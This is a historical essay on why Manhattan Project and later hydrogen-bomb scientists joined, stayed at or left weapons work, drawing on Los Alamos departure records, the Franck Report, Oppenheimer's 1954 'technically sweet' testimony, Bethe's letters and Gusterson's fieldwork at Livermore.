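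Operators and builders are a poor comparison for physicists, because most of them did not know what they were making and could find similar work elsewhere. But their turnover shows how easily a few resignations prompted by the fading German threat could have escaped notice. If scientists at Los Alamos had resigned at a tenth of the operators' rate, about 2 in every 100 would have left in six months for ordinary reasons such as illness or a better job. Rotblat left because the German threat had faded, but his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife. Any other scientist who hid the same reason would look like part of the ordinary turnover, so the one known departure is a minimum.

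Many of the technical staff were soldiers who could not resign, so the fact that they stayed is not evidence about their motives. The army's Special Engineer Detachment, made up of soldiers with scientific or technical training who worked in the laboratory, had 1,823 men by October 1945, according to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). An officer who served at S Site, where the laboratory cast and shaped its explosives, remembered the staff there as almost entirely military. Young civilians could resign, but Wellerstein notes that they needed draft deferments, which they might lose if they left the laboratory.

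### How many departures to expect

An example with invented numbers shows how much can be inferred from the departures that did not happen. Suppose that at the end of 1944, 40 of 100 civilian scientists wanted to stay only because of Germany. All 40 would have left if they had learned at once that the danger was over, had seen no other reason to continue and had been free to go.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 40 were convinced before Germany surrendered, and the other 30 changed their minds when it did. Half of each group accepted the war with Japan as a new reason to stay. Of those who did not, four in five still stayed because leaving carried risks such as the draft, a damaged career or trouble with the security officers.

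| | Before the surrender | From the surrender to the Trinity test |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced that Germany was no longer a danger | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, not persuaded by the war with Japan | 5 | 15 |
| Of these, willing to pay the cost of leaving | 1 | 3 |

Only 4 people leave instead of 40, because the war with Japan halves the number who want to go and the difficulty of leaving keeps four-fifths of those who still want to go from doing so. Because the news arrives late, most of these departures are delayed until the last ten weeks before the test, when a scientist might well decide to wait and see it.

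If 300 civilian scientists at Los Alamos were free to resign (another invented number), four in 100 leaving would mean 12 departures, but historians know of one. One departure would be about right if only 3 or 4 scientists in 100 had been staying purely because of Germany. It would also be about right if 40 in 100 had been, provided that four-fifths of them accepted Japan as a reason to stay and only one in twenty of the rest was willing to accept the consequences of leaving.

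Those last assumptions are strong but not absurd. American soldiers were dying in the Pacific, and the invasion of Japan was due to begin in November. Rotblat left under suspicion of spying, and few others had a post waiting for them, as he did in Liverpool. So the fact that so few left refutes the claim that a large share of the scientists would walk out as soon as Germany was beaten, but it is much weaker evidence of how many had been working mainly out of fear.

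A scientist who no longer saw the point of the work had less drastic options than resigning, such as slowing down, asking awkward questions or signing a protest. If fear of Germany had been the main motive, many scientists should have done these things in the spring of 1945, even those who could not resign. There was much more of this at Chicago than at Los Alamos, where Robert Wilson's meeting was almost the only example.

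### Chicago and Los Alamos

The Met Lab had largely solved its main technical problems by then, and its scientists had begun to discuss what atomic energy would mean after the war. John Simpson, one of the younger physicists, recalled such discussions from 1944 onward. The army ordered the scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway. Simpson did not know at first that senior colleagues, including James Franck and Leo Szilard, were already discussing the same questions.

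Szilard was among the first to fear a German bomb, and in 1939 he helped persuade Einstein to write to Roosevelt. In March 1945 he prepared a memorandum for the president on the dangers atomic weapons would later pose to the United States. Roosevelt died before they could meet. Szilard instead took the memorandum to Byrnes, who thought an American bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

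In June a Met Lab committee of seven, chaired by Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. It advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. The committee argued that an unannounced attack would lose the country public support abroad, start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. In July Szilard circulated a petition that opposed the bomb's use on moral grounds, and the laboratory polled its scientists on how the weapon should be used.

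None of these documents was a survey of why the scientists had joined or why they were still there. A chemist who wanted a demonstration before an attack might have come to Chicago out of fear, curiosity or ambition. The protesters kept their jobs while they tried to influence what the government would do with the bomb.

Their conduct is still some evidence that fear had motivated them. Szilard worked for a bomb while he thought Germany might get one, then campaigned against its use once Japan, which had no bomb, was the only enemy left. His positions were consistent if he wanted the bomb only as a defence against Hitler. Someone who cared mainly about whether the device would work had no reason to object in July 1945, when the test was so near.

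The German threat disappeared for both laboratories at about the same time, so something else must explain why scientists debated at Chicago and mostly did not at Los Alamos. Byers points to the workload. The timing supports her, because the Chicago discussions began in 1944 as the technical work eased, mostly before Goudsmit had reported anything. People at Los Alamos were working towards a deadline and may have had no energy left for politics.

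The two directors, Compton and Oppenheimer, held similar views. Both sat on the panel of four scientists who told the government in June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They may have differed in how they handled dissent. Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson, but added a covering note that Byers thinks was meant to weaken its effect. Oppenheimer warned Wilson against holding his meeting, then attended and dominated it. A persuasive director at an isolated site could probably discourage debate more effectively than Compton could at a city university, but one meeting is weak evidence for that.

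Secrecy is a weaker explanation. It was strict at Los Alamos, where censors read the mail and discouraged the staff from making friends in Santa Fe. This kept the scientists from talking to outsiders, but they could still talk to one another. The debate flourished at Chicago, even though the army tried to restrict discussion inside the laboratory there.

The two laboratories also employed different people. At Chicago, Szilard was unusually political, and he, Franck and Eugene Rabinowitch, who prepared summaries of the discussions there, were refugees from Europe. But the other four members of the Franck committee were Americans, and Los Alamos had plenty of refugees too, including Bethe and Weisskopf. A few energetic organisers may have mattered more than the mix of staff.

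Many of the same scientists were still at Los Alamos in the autumn of 1945, after the deadline had passed, and they argued at length about what the laboratory should become. Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, an official account of Los Alamos after August 1945, record that one of the laboratory's most senior members led a group who wanted to abandon the place and leave it as a monument. Others wanted only peaceful research, and others thought that weapons work had to continue. Scientists who had been quiet in June were evidently capable of debate, which counts against the idea that Los Alamos had simply hired people without political interests.

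Workload is therefore the best of these explanations, but it does not settle the dispute over motives. Physicists may have been too busy to think about Germany because the problem fascinated them, or because they had a deadline and a lot of dull assembly work to finish. In either case, we would expect them to stay silent until the bomb worked and argue afterwards. Peace and the publicity after Hiroshima also made it easier to speak, so the change at Los Alamos had more than one cause.

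### After August 1945

When Japan surrendered, technical work at Los Alamos nearly stopped, and then people began to leave. Oppenheimer resigned in October. Truslow and Smith list eight people who had led the laboratory's technical divisions at the end of the war, and all eight had left by 8 February 1946. They included Bethe, Wilson, Robert Bacher and Enrico Fermi. Norris Bradbury, the physicist and naval officer who succeeded Oppenheimer, expected the staff to fall to about a third of its wartime size.

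The clearest numbers are for the Special Engineer Detachment, which shrank from 1,823 men in October 1945 to 403 in June 1946, before regular soldiers brought it back up to about 800 by December. Truslow and Smith say that about 150 people, roughly one-eighth of the laboratory's staff, worked on the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, which implies a total staff of about 1,200. The town's population meanwhile rose to about 10,000 because civilians with families were replacing single soldiers, so we can't tell from its growth whether scientists wanted to stay.

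The soldiers who worked hard on the bomb were not necessarily fascinated by the problem. Truslow and Smith say that the large majority had worked diligently and successfully during the war, but that when peace came they felt "complete apathy" about the laboratory and wanted only to go home. The laboratory offered the best of them civilian jobs and help with an early discharge. In the machine shops, which had employed up to 120 soldiers, about 30 accepted.

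According to *Nuclear testing continues*, a history published by the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, the young men whom the army had drafted out of college were very eager to finish their education, and much of the technical staff at Los Alamos left with them. Civilian graduate students had to weigh returning to their studies against the families they had started during the war.

Senior scientists had different prospects. Many were on leave from universities, which were rebuilding their departments and competing for physicists whose prestige had never been higher. Industrial firms made offers too. Truslow and Smith say that the salaries tempted people to "shop around", and that because the war ended just as the academic year was starting, most of the academics could not go straight back to teaching. The dates they give for the division leaders fit this. Six of the eight left between 20 December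 and 17 January, when a new university term was about to start and more than four months after the Japanese surrender. (Their own summary puts one of the six, George Kistiakowsky, in October instead.)

Success, peace and university posts all arrived within a few months, and each gave scientists a reason to leave, though under somewhat different conditions. Those who had stayed for the puzzle should have gone once it was solved, unless they were offered a better one. Bradbury, the laboratory's director, did offer one. On 1 October 1945 he proposed to study the feasibility of the Super, the early name for the hydrogen bomb, and suggested further tests like Trinity. OSTI's *Los Alamos After the War* quotes him as saying that the tests would provide "some intellectual stimulus" and that another "might even be FUN". He also argued that the country needed the weapons for its bargaining position.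 He evidently thought the appeal to fun would persuade some of his listeners, but most of the senior ones left anyway.

The tests at Bikini give better evidence of technical fascination. Few of the scientists cared about the ordnance side of the work, and many doubted they would learn enough to justify the effort. The laboratory had to offer extra pay to get people to take part, partly because overseas duty was unpopular. But the work had also lost much of its appeal, even though this was the same kind of bomb that had absorbed them a year before.

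Comfort and money mattered as well. In February 1946 the water pipes froze for weeks, and trucks brought water up from the Rio Grande. Truslow and Smith believe that the shortage made people who were already unhappy leave sooner. In May the laboratory announced that from September it would generally stop paying the travel costs of staff who went home. The announcement was meant to make the undecided choose, and it did. For some of them, the reasons for and against staying must have been nearly balanced if travel costs could settle the matter.

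Scientists were still leaving Los Alamos in September 1946. That month John Manley, a senior physicist there, wrote to Groves that they were leaving so fast that the United States could not maintain the position on new weapons it had advertised to the world. Y-12's *Production work up for grabs* reports his warning that this endangered national security. Neither Germany nor Japan was a danger by then, and the Soviet Union had no bomb, so Manley's alarm was not enough to keep his colleagues at Los Alamos.

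Some scientists stayed even when other employers offered more money. Truslow and Smith attributed this to the prospect of interesting work, a belief that the nation needed it, loyalty to the laboratory where many had begun their careers, and the beauty of the surrounding country. They relied on accounts from the laboratory's managers and did not survey the staff, so these are the reasons managers thought had kept people there.

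Scientists probably felt free to leave mainly because the war was over, and the university calendar explains the timing. Most of the senior scientists stayed through the German surrender and left within six months of the Japanese surrender, as we would expect if they felt bound to the war effort as a whole. That motive is weaker than fear of a rival, since nobody feared a Japanese bomb, and it would have kept a physicist working on radar just as well.

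Truslow and Smith say that some of the senior scientists who left had strong convictions about taking any future part in weapons research, but that a larger number saw a need for it to continue and were willing, to varying degrees, to help. Los Alamos hired many of its former members as consultants. In April 1946 Edward Teller led a secret conference there on the Super. Six days of technical meetings at the laboratory in August drew 57 visitors, including consultants and staff from other Manhattan Project laboratories.

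## Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark and the hydrogen bomb record

In 1954, Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. People quote this remark more often than any other to support the fascination explanation, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton later paraphrased it to explain his own work. Oppenheimer made it while defending his record on the hydrogen bomb to a board that had to advise the government on whether to keep trusting him with secrets.

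William Borden, a former aide to the congressional committee on atomic energy, had accused Oppenheimer in November 1953 of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and held a hearing the following April. The hearing board asked why he had opposed the weapon in 1949 and whether he had kept opposing it after President Truman ordered the work to continue. In June the AEC ruled that he was a security risk.

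### The two passages

Oppenheimer first used the phrase on Tuesday 13 April (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*), when his own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, was questioning him about his advice on the hydrogen bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," Oppenheimer said, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb. He did not think anybody had opposed making it, though there had been some debate about what to do with it afterwards.

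People who quote the remark usually stop there, but Oppenheimer went on to apply it to the advice he was defending. He said he could hardly imagine his committee's October 1949 report having the same tone if its members had known what they learned by early 1951. He added that some members might disagree.

He returned to the subject on Friday 16 April, when he was asked about his moral objections to the weapon and how he had come to accept it. He answered that his feelings about developing it changed once he saw how to do it. The 1949 programme, he said, made so little technical sense that one could argue against having the weapon even if it was possible. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problems of what to do with the weapon.

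The change he meant came from Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in early 1951. Earlier designs used an atomic bomb to heat the hydrogen fuel, and calculations suggested that the reaction would die out. Teller and Ulam proposed using the atomic bomb to compress the fuel, which removed many of the obstacles at once.

The stenographer made errors, so a single pronoun or tense in these passages is weak evidence. FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* gives an example in which Oppenheimer apparently said that you can't make an omelet rise twice, but the record has "an anomalous rise". He used the word "sweet" on two different days, though, so that word is probably right. The chairman had also told the witnesses that the proceedings were strictly confidential, so Oppenheimer was speaking to the board and probably did not expect the public to read his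 words. The AEC published a censored transcript in June anyway, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

### What the committee advised in 1949

The report he was explaining came from the General Advisory Committee (GAC), which Oppenheimer chaired and whose nine scientists and engineers advised the AEC. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years before many Americans expected it to, and within weeks several physicists, a senator and one of the AEC's commissioners were calling for an all-out effort to build the Super. The AEC asked the committee for its opinion, and eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October.

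*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reconstructs the debate from minutes, letters and diaries. The committee wanted more and better atomic bombs but opposed the Super. They disliked the design, partly because nobody could learn much about it without exploding a complete bomb, and they doubted that the Super was a good use of money and scarce materials. They also objected that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, and that it went much further than the atomic bomb towards a policy of exterminating civilians.

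Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light".

In December, Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology and one of the six, quantified the objection about resources. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys about a hundred times the area. He thought that about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for the extra time and effort, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or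 three times as much area as atomic bombs made with the same resources.

A better design could answer that kind of objection, which supports Oppenheimer's claim that the report would have had a different tone in 1951. But the committee also thought there was a better than even chance of developing the Super within five years. The majority still asked the country to give it up, mainly because it would kill too many people, and the Teller-Ulam idea did not change that.

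### Three ways to read the remark

Oppenheimer's remark can hardly be a confession of his own motive for building the hydrogen bomb, because he was advising the government about the weapon, not building it. In his case, "go ahead and do it" meant that he stopped advising against it. According to his testimony, he asked Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951 whether it wanted him back, after Teller complained about the leadership there, but Norris Bradbury, the director, showed no interest. The most popular reading takes the remark as a confession that scientists cannot resist an elegant piece of work and think about the consequences later. The wording gives this some support, because he spoke in general terms and "sweet" is a word about pleasure.

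Another difficulty comes from a letter Oppenheimer wrote to Conant on 21 October 1949, nine days before the committee finished its report. He said it would be folly to oppose exploring the Super. "We have always known it had to be done," he wrote, although he was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work. He therefore thought the work necessary when the design was far from technically sweet, and then signed a report against it although the design had not changed.

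The remark can also be read as saying that governments and their advisers settle whether they can build a weapon before they discuss whether they want it. This reading fits the rest of both answers better, because Oppenheimer was talking about the tone of a report and which questions remained open. Galison and Bernstein partly agree with him about his example, the atomic bomb, saying that virtually no scientist challenged its development before the defeat of Germany.

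"Nobody" is too strong, though. Ludwik Wertenstein told Rotblat in 1939 that he would not work on such a bomb, and Oppenheimer was unlikely to meet people who felt that way at Los Alamos. The example also doesn't show that technical sweetness was the reason. When Oppenheimer and a few colleagues met at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, they thought the atomic bomb was a fairly simple job that might challenge industry, and they found the hydrogen bomb more interesting. If hardly anyone opposed a bomb that its designers at first thought routine, the war with Germany is a better explanation than technical sweetness.

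The hydrogen bomb record only partly supports Oppenheimer's remark. The scientists argued about the bomb in 1949, before they had a good design, which is consistent with his claim that they could argue precisely because the design was bad. But his claim is contradicted by September 1945, when he and three other senior scientists advised against developing the weapon, though they had reported in August that its technical prospects were "quite favorable". One of them, Arthur Compton, wrote that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won at such a human cost. In 1952, when the sweet design already existed, Oppenheimer sat on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first full test. Both times he argued about what to do before the technical success.

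The third reading is that Oppenheimer was defending himself against an accusation of obstruction. He needed an innocent reason for opposing the project in 1949 and accepting it in 1951, and a change in the technical facts provided one. He gave the first answer to his own lawyer, who presumably knew roughly what he would say. Another of his lawyers later asked Hans Bethe much the same hypothetical question, whether his attitude in 1949 would have been different if the new idea had existed then.

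The defence was odd in some ways. It made Oppenheimer look less thoughtful than the report he had signed, and he weakened it by admitting that his colleagues might disagree. It also left out Conant, the first and firmest opponent on the committee. In a 1957 interview, Oppenheimer attributed his change of mind in October 1949 largely to Conant, who "just wouldn't have this", and suggested that going along with him had been a mistake. By then Oppenheimer had lost his clearance and had no board to persuade, so this explanation is rather more believable than the technical one.

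Oppenheimer's remark may be true even though he made it in his own defence, and many people did change their positions around the time of the Teller-Ulam idea. But the remark is weak evidence of why anyone worked on a bomb, and what the scientists did is a better guide.

### Who changed their minds, and when

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of what moved scientists than the atomic bomb, because the events that might have influenced them were spread over several years. With the atomic bomb, the end of the war, success and job offers came almost together. Galison and Bernstein divide the hydrogen bomb's history into five stages, and leading scientists took new positions on the weapon in each.

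| Stage | What began it | Positions of leading scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 to August 1945 | Wartime planning | Oppenheimer, Fermi, Bethe and Teller favour the Super |
| August 1945 to early 1947 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence oppose it; Teller still favours it |
| Early 1947 to August 1949 | Failure of the plan for international control | Fermi and later Compton favour it again; Oppenheimer and Conant reluctantly go along |
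| August 1949 to mid-1950 | First Soviet atomic test | Lawrence, Teller and Luis Alvarez campaign for it; Conant, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Rabi and Bethe oppose it |
| From mid-1950 | Korean War, then the Teller-Ulam idea | Open opposition fades; Bethe, Fermi and Rabi work on it at least part time |

The first four stages count against fascination as the main cause. The Super was an interesting problem throughout, and for most of the period nobody knew how to solve it. Yet opinions about it reversed several times, when a bomb destroyed a city, when diplomacy failed, and when the Soviet Union tested a weapon.

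Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, is a good example. He had paid little or no attention to the Super since the war. Within about two weeks of the news of the Soviet test, he and Alvarez, a physicist at his laboratory, were in Washington telling a senator that for the first time they were afraid of America losing a war. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman and an opponent of the weapon, complained in his diary that the two men were "drooling over" it. Lilienthal may have been right about their mood, but Lawrence could have become this enthusiastic at any time in the previous four years, and the Soviet test was all that had changed.

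The same test moved other people in the opposite direction. Conant and Oppenheimer had gone along with a slow programme since 1947. They turned against the Super just when the rival became more dangerous, because they thought a crash programme would start a race that restraint might prevent. A threat gives a scientist a reason to act, but he may decide that it is safer to stop a weapon than to build it.

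Truman approved the programme on 31 January 1950. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and attended the 1946 conference on the Super, had been spying for the Soviet Union. Teller published an appeal for physicists to return to the weapons laboratories, but few did. In late March, Bradbury was still complaining that Los Alamos lacked theoreticians, and that the lack of enthusiasm among men like Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf affected the people they influenced.

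Neither explanation easily accounts for this shortage. The rival was more frightening than at any time since the war, and Bradbury was offering an important unsolved problem, but most of the physicists he wanted stayed at their universities. Many of them had moral objections or were doing research they liked. Bradbury also could not tell them how interesting the problem was, because the state of the work was secret.

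Fermi began working on the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision, even though he had called it evil three months earlier. John Wheeler was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC asked him to join, and he later said he certainly did not want to. He changed his mind after Niels Bohr asked him at breakfast whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. By the spring of 1950, before the Korean War, he was at Los Alamos. Wheeler gave this account in interviews decades later, but in it he was reluctant to do the work and went because of the Soviet threat.

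Wheeler tried to persuade Richard Feynman, his former student, to follow him. On 29 March 1951 he wrote to Feynman that he put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more. Wheeler was setting up a group at Princeton, and he told Feynman he would make more difference there than anywhere else in the country. Feynman, who had joined the Manhattan Project out of fear of Germany, declined.

### Why 1951 is hard to interpret

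Galison and Bernstein conclude that the turning point for most of the scientists was the Teller-Ulam idea. After it, the bomb was a definite project, opposition subsided, and several of the chief opponents were working on it. They add that the design attracted some physicists for purely technical reasons, which seems to support Oppenheimer's remark.

Their conclusion rests on the careers of a dozen or so prominent people, and they do not count how many changed sides each month. They also report that Fermi was already at work in 1950 and that the Korean War had brought in Bethe and other holdouts as consultants. These people were already contributing reluctantly, and the idea of 1951 made them willing.

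The larger difficulty is that the new design also made a Soviet hydrogen bomb seem more likely. If American physicists could find a way to build one, Soviet physicists presumably could too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist in late 1950 saw a 20 per cent chance that the weapon was possible and, if it was, a 60 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would build it within ten years. He would then have put the chance of a Soviet bomb in that time at 12 per cent. If the Teller-Ulam idea raised his first figure to 95 per cent, the chance of a Soviet bomb would rise to 57 per cent, although nobody had learned anything new about the Soviet programme.

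The work therefore became more attractive and more urgent in the same few weeks. A physicist who joined in the summer of 1951 might have been responding to either change or both.

Other objections weakened at about the same time. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones, and the new design was expected to require giving up comparatively few. The president had made his decision, and open opposition looked futile. Someone who had opposed the Super in 1949 because it wasted plutonium could change his mind in 1951 without feeling either fear or fascination.

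If the United States had found an ugly design that worked, fear would have drawn people to it as strongly as to the elegant one, while fascination would have drawn far fewer. That comparison isn't available, but the year before the breakthrough is close to a different test of the two explanations.

### How they took the bad news

In 1950, calculations by Ulam and Fermi suggested that the Super would not work. This should have relieved anyone who mainly wanted to be safe from a Soviet hydrogen bomb, because the Soviets could not build a physically impossible weapon either, and disappointed anyone who wanted to see the bomb work. Success in 1951, by contrast, gave both kinds of people a reason to join.

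Ulam recalled in his memoirs that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad" to hear of the difficulties, and that Teller once cried in frustration at the news. John von Neumann, another mathematician who supported the project, never became discouraged.

Teller's tears suggest that he had more at stake than national security. Well before he could cite a Soviet bomb as the reason, he spent nearly all of the last year of the war on the Super, with Oppenheimer's permission, while his colleagues were trying to finish the atomic bomb. The Super could not have been ready in time to affect the war against Germany. He was just as enthusiastic about it once the enemy was the Soviet Union, as one would expect if the Soviet threat was partly a substitute for the German one.

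Teller's early and deep distrust of the Soviet Union weakens this conclusion, because he may have had it in mind all along. He also did not accept that the calculations had proved the weapon impossible. If he believed a solution existed and that the Americans were failing to find it, the results would have frightened as well as disappointed him. The description of his tears comes from Ulam, who wrote it about 25 years later and whose own work had produced the discouraging results.

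### Bethe's refusal and return

Hans Bethe's record is the most useful because he stated in advance what would change his mind. He had raised no objection to the Super during the war, and in 1949 he took out a patent on it. After the Soviet test he seriously considered returning to Los Alamos full time, and Teller visited him at Cornell to persuade him to go.

Bethe then talked it over with Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek, fellow émigré physicists. He and Weisskopf agreed that even if the United States won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve. The three were so agitated that Weisskopf and Placzek went home in each other's coats and Bethe missed his plane. Bethe decided not to join. He wrote to Weisskopf on 31 October that he had felt much better after talking to them, so this part of the story does not depend on later memory.

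In February 1950, two weeks after Truman's announcement, Bethe told Bradbury that developing the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong and unwise for national security, and that he would stay out of all discussions of it. He added that he might reconsider if war broke out. In public he said the only reason to develop the bomb was that the Russians might do so first and force the United States to surrender.

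Lewis Strauss, a former naval officer and the AEC commissioner who most strongly supported the Super, hoped that reading parts of Fuchs's confession would "straighten Bethe out". The spy case did not change Bethe's position. He started work on the Super that summer, after war broke out in Korea in June.

Bethe testified at Oppenheimer's hearing (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*) that his main motive in the summer of 1950 was the hope of proving the hydrogen bomb impossible, which would have been the greatest security the United States could have. Once the Teller-Ulam idea made it very likely that the weapon would work, he felt that "we should have that first and as soon as possible". This change of purpose may explain why Galison and Bernstein sometimes date his consulting to 1950 and sometimes to about the time of the Teller-Ulam idea.

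One can be suspicious of this explanation because Bethe was Oppenheimer's friend and a witness for him, and it made their opposition in 1949 look like a reasonable judgment on the facts available. A fascinated physicist would also try to find out whether something was possible, whatever he hoped the answer would be. Bethe plainly admired Teller's idea, calling it a stroke of genius and comparing it with the discovery of relativity, though not in importance.

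Bethe's letter of February 1950 is stronger evidence than these suspicions. In it he named war as the condition for changing his mind, before there was a war and when he had no return to weapons work to excuse. War began four months later, and he went back. His conduct could have contradicted the letter, whereas an explanation given afterwards can be made to fit any conduct. Fear of a rival was very probably a real motive for Bethe, and the design may have made the work more enjoyable once he was there.

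Bethe and Oppenheimer responded very differently to the same idea. Bethe found the lawyer's hypothetical question very difficult and said only that his attitude in 1949 might have been different. His reason was that if the weapon could be built, the United States should have it first. Oppenheimer, speaking of the same change, said that nobody could argue with a programme so sweet, and his remark became famous because he gave that reason instead of Bethe's.

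### York's reasons for joining

Herbert York was in his late twenties when he joined the hydrogen bomb work, and he had none of Bethe's standing. In *The Advisors*, his 1976 history of the decision, he listed his reasons for joining: the growing seriousness of the Cold War, the scientific and technical challenge, and the chance to work with Teller, Bethe, Fermi, von Neumann and Wheeler, who were heroes to physicists of his age.

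Like Weisskopf, York did not say which of his reasons were essential. By 1976 he had become a critic of the arms race, so he had little reason to exaggerate the Soviet danger and perhaps some reason to play it down. This makes it more believable that the danger was one of his motives.

It is curious that his list includes Bethe and Fermi, since both had opposed the weapon and Bethe at first came hoping to show that nobody could build it. A young physicist who saw them working on it may not have known this. Bradbury had complained that the reluctance of such men kept others away. York's account suggests that when they did come, whatever their reasons, their presence attracted others.

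York also had no clearance to read the committee's report of October 1949. He knew its arguments only from Teller and Lawrence, who thought them wrong and foolish, and he first read the report in 1974. We can therefore infer little from his choice about how he would have weighed the threat and the technical appeal against the report's moral case had he read it.

### The technological imperative

On 16 April Oppenheimer also said that once he saw how to build the weapon, it was clear that one had to at least make it. Others in the debate talked similarly about what had to be done, and Galison and Bernstein distinguish three claims they made.

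The first is abstract. Teller held that science by its nature pursues whatever it can discover, that nobody can stop it, and that it would be wrong to try. He thought scientists should find out how the laws of nature work and how they could serve people, and leave others to decide whether to use the results. Oppenheimer expressed a similar view in November 1945 with the phrase "organic necessity".

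The second is the political argument that scientists owe their fellow citizens whatever they can develop, and that the elected government is responsible for how it is used. Bradbury had given a version of this in 1945, when he compared studying the Super to studying cancer. Doctors have to know how bad a disease can get, but that does not mean they want anyone to catch it.

The third claim, the competitive one, is that if the weapon is feasible, the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union guarantees that one of them will build it, so American scientists have a duty to make sure their country is first. Unlike the other two claims, this one depends on there being a rival. It also depends on the weapon being feasible, so the Teller-Ulam idea made it much stronger. Bethe's reason for continuing in 1951 was a clear example of this claim.

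Oppenheimer's "had to" could refer to an abstract duty or a competitive one, and his words on 16 April are consistent with both. A person can also sincerely believe in any of these duties without being motivated by it. Someone who loves the work will welcome the abstract claim, because it turns what he wants to do into an obligation. Ulam, who said he never had moral doubts about the Super, argued that calculating physical phenomena was not immoral, and that it was conceited to think your refusal to work on something would prevent it from being done. Both arguments would have excused his work equally well whether his motive was curiosity, fear or simply his job at Los Alamos.

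Einstein and Weisskopf rejected this passivity. They thought scientists' knowledge gave them a special responsibility to oppose the next weapon. In October 1949 Oppenheimer had challenged the premise of the competitive claim, telling Alvarez over lunch that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. Alvarez concluded that the programme was dead and went back to California.

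## Fieldwork in an American weapons laboratory

The physicists who argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were famous, and historians have their letters. Many more people made a career of designing nuclear weapons over the next forty years, and few outsiders knew their names. In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore, the California town whose weapons laboratory Herbert York had first directed, to find out why they did this work. He wrote about them in *Nuclear Rites* (University of California Press, 1996).

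Gusterson had worked for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the arms race, which once sent him to a high school to debate a Livermore weapons designer named Tom Ramos. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he was shocked to discover he liked Ramos.

He had no security clearance and could enter the laboratory only as far as the cafeteria. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) puts his stay at two and a half years. He shared three houses with laboratory employees, went to their churches and bars, and played on their basketball and baseball teams. A student's father, who designed weapons, spent three hours telling him his life story and gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. According to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002), he eventually drew on more than 100 taped interviews.

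Gusterson therefore never watched the designers at work, and he only heard their reasons for taking the job after the fact, sometimes decades later. He warned that memories change too much for interviews or surveys to be objective. Finding interviewees through a chain of introductions also misses people who turned down a job at Livermore, and they could have told him a good deal about why people accepted or refused.

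The chain of introductions started with the student's father, who had escaped from North Korea as a young man and wanted to help fight communism. If his acquaintances were like him, Gusterson should have met mostly committed anti-communists, but he didn't.

### Why they took the job

Many of the designers had protested against the Vietnam War or taken part in the civil rights movement, though Gusterson had expected to find Reagan Republicans. In his recorded talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he says that more of them were liberal than conservative. In a 2008 interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he more cautiously described a mixture of the two. He found Los Alamos somewhat more Republican.

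When Gusterson asked the weapons scientists why they had taken the job, they mentioned the teamwork, the supercomputers, the lasers and a relaxed atmosphere in which nobody had to wear a tie. They said little about politics. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* adds that many had wanted to avoid the low pay, grant proposals and tenure battles of a university, and the limits industry would have put on their research. A professor who had taught some of them told Gusterson that his kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the cut-throat ones became professors.

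Others put more weight on money. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, quotes a passage from the book in which Donald King, a former administrator, says that most employees probably came because, like him, they needed work and the pay was good. King had joined the antinuclear movement, so he may have thought poorly of his old colleagues, but he included himself. *At Peace With The Bomb*, an essay by a physicist on a weapons laboratory's staff, also lists high pay, job security, good benefits and travel to scientific meetings. The town helped too, with a low crime rate and very good schools, according to McMaster University's teaching notes on Gusterson's work.

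These reasons are more believable because they are unheroic, but the question also encouraged practical answers. People who are asked why they chose an employer will compare it with other employers, and a physicist who took the Soviet danger for granted might not have mentioned it.

Scientists who joined a weapons laboratory also did not always work on weapons. The physicist who wrote *At Peace With The Bomb* spent most of his first eighteen years or so there on the kind of research that university professors publish.

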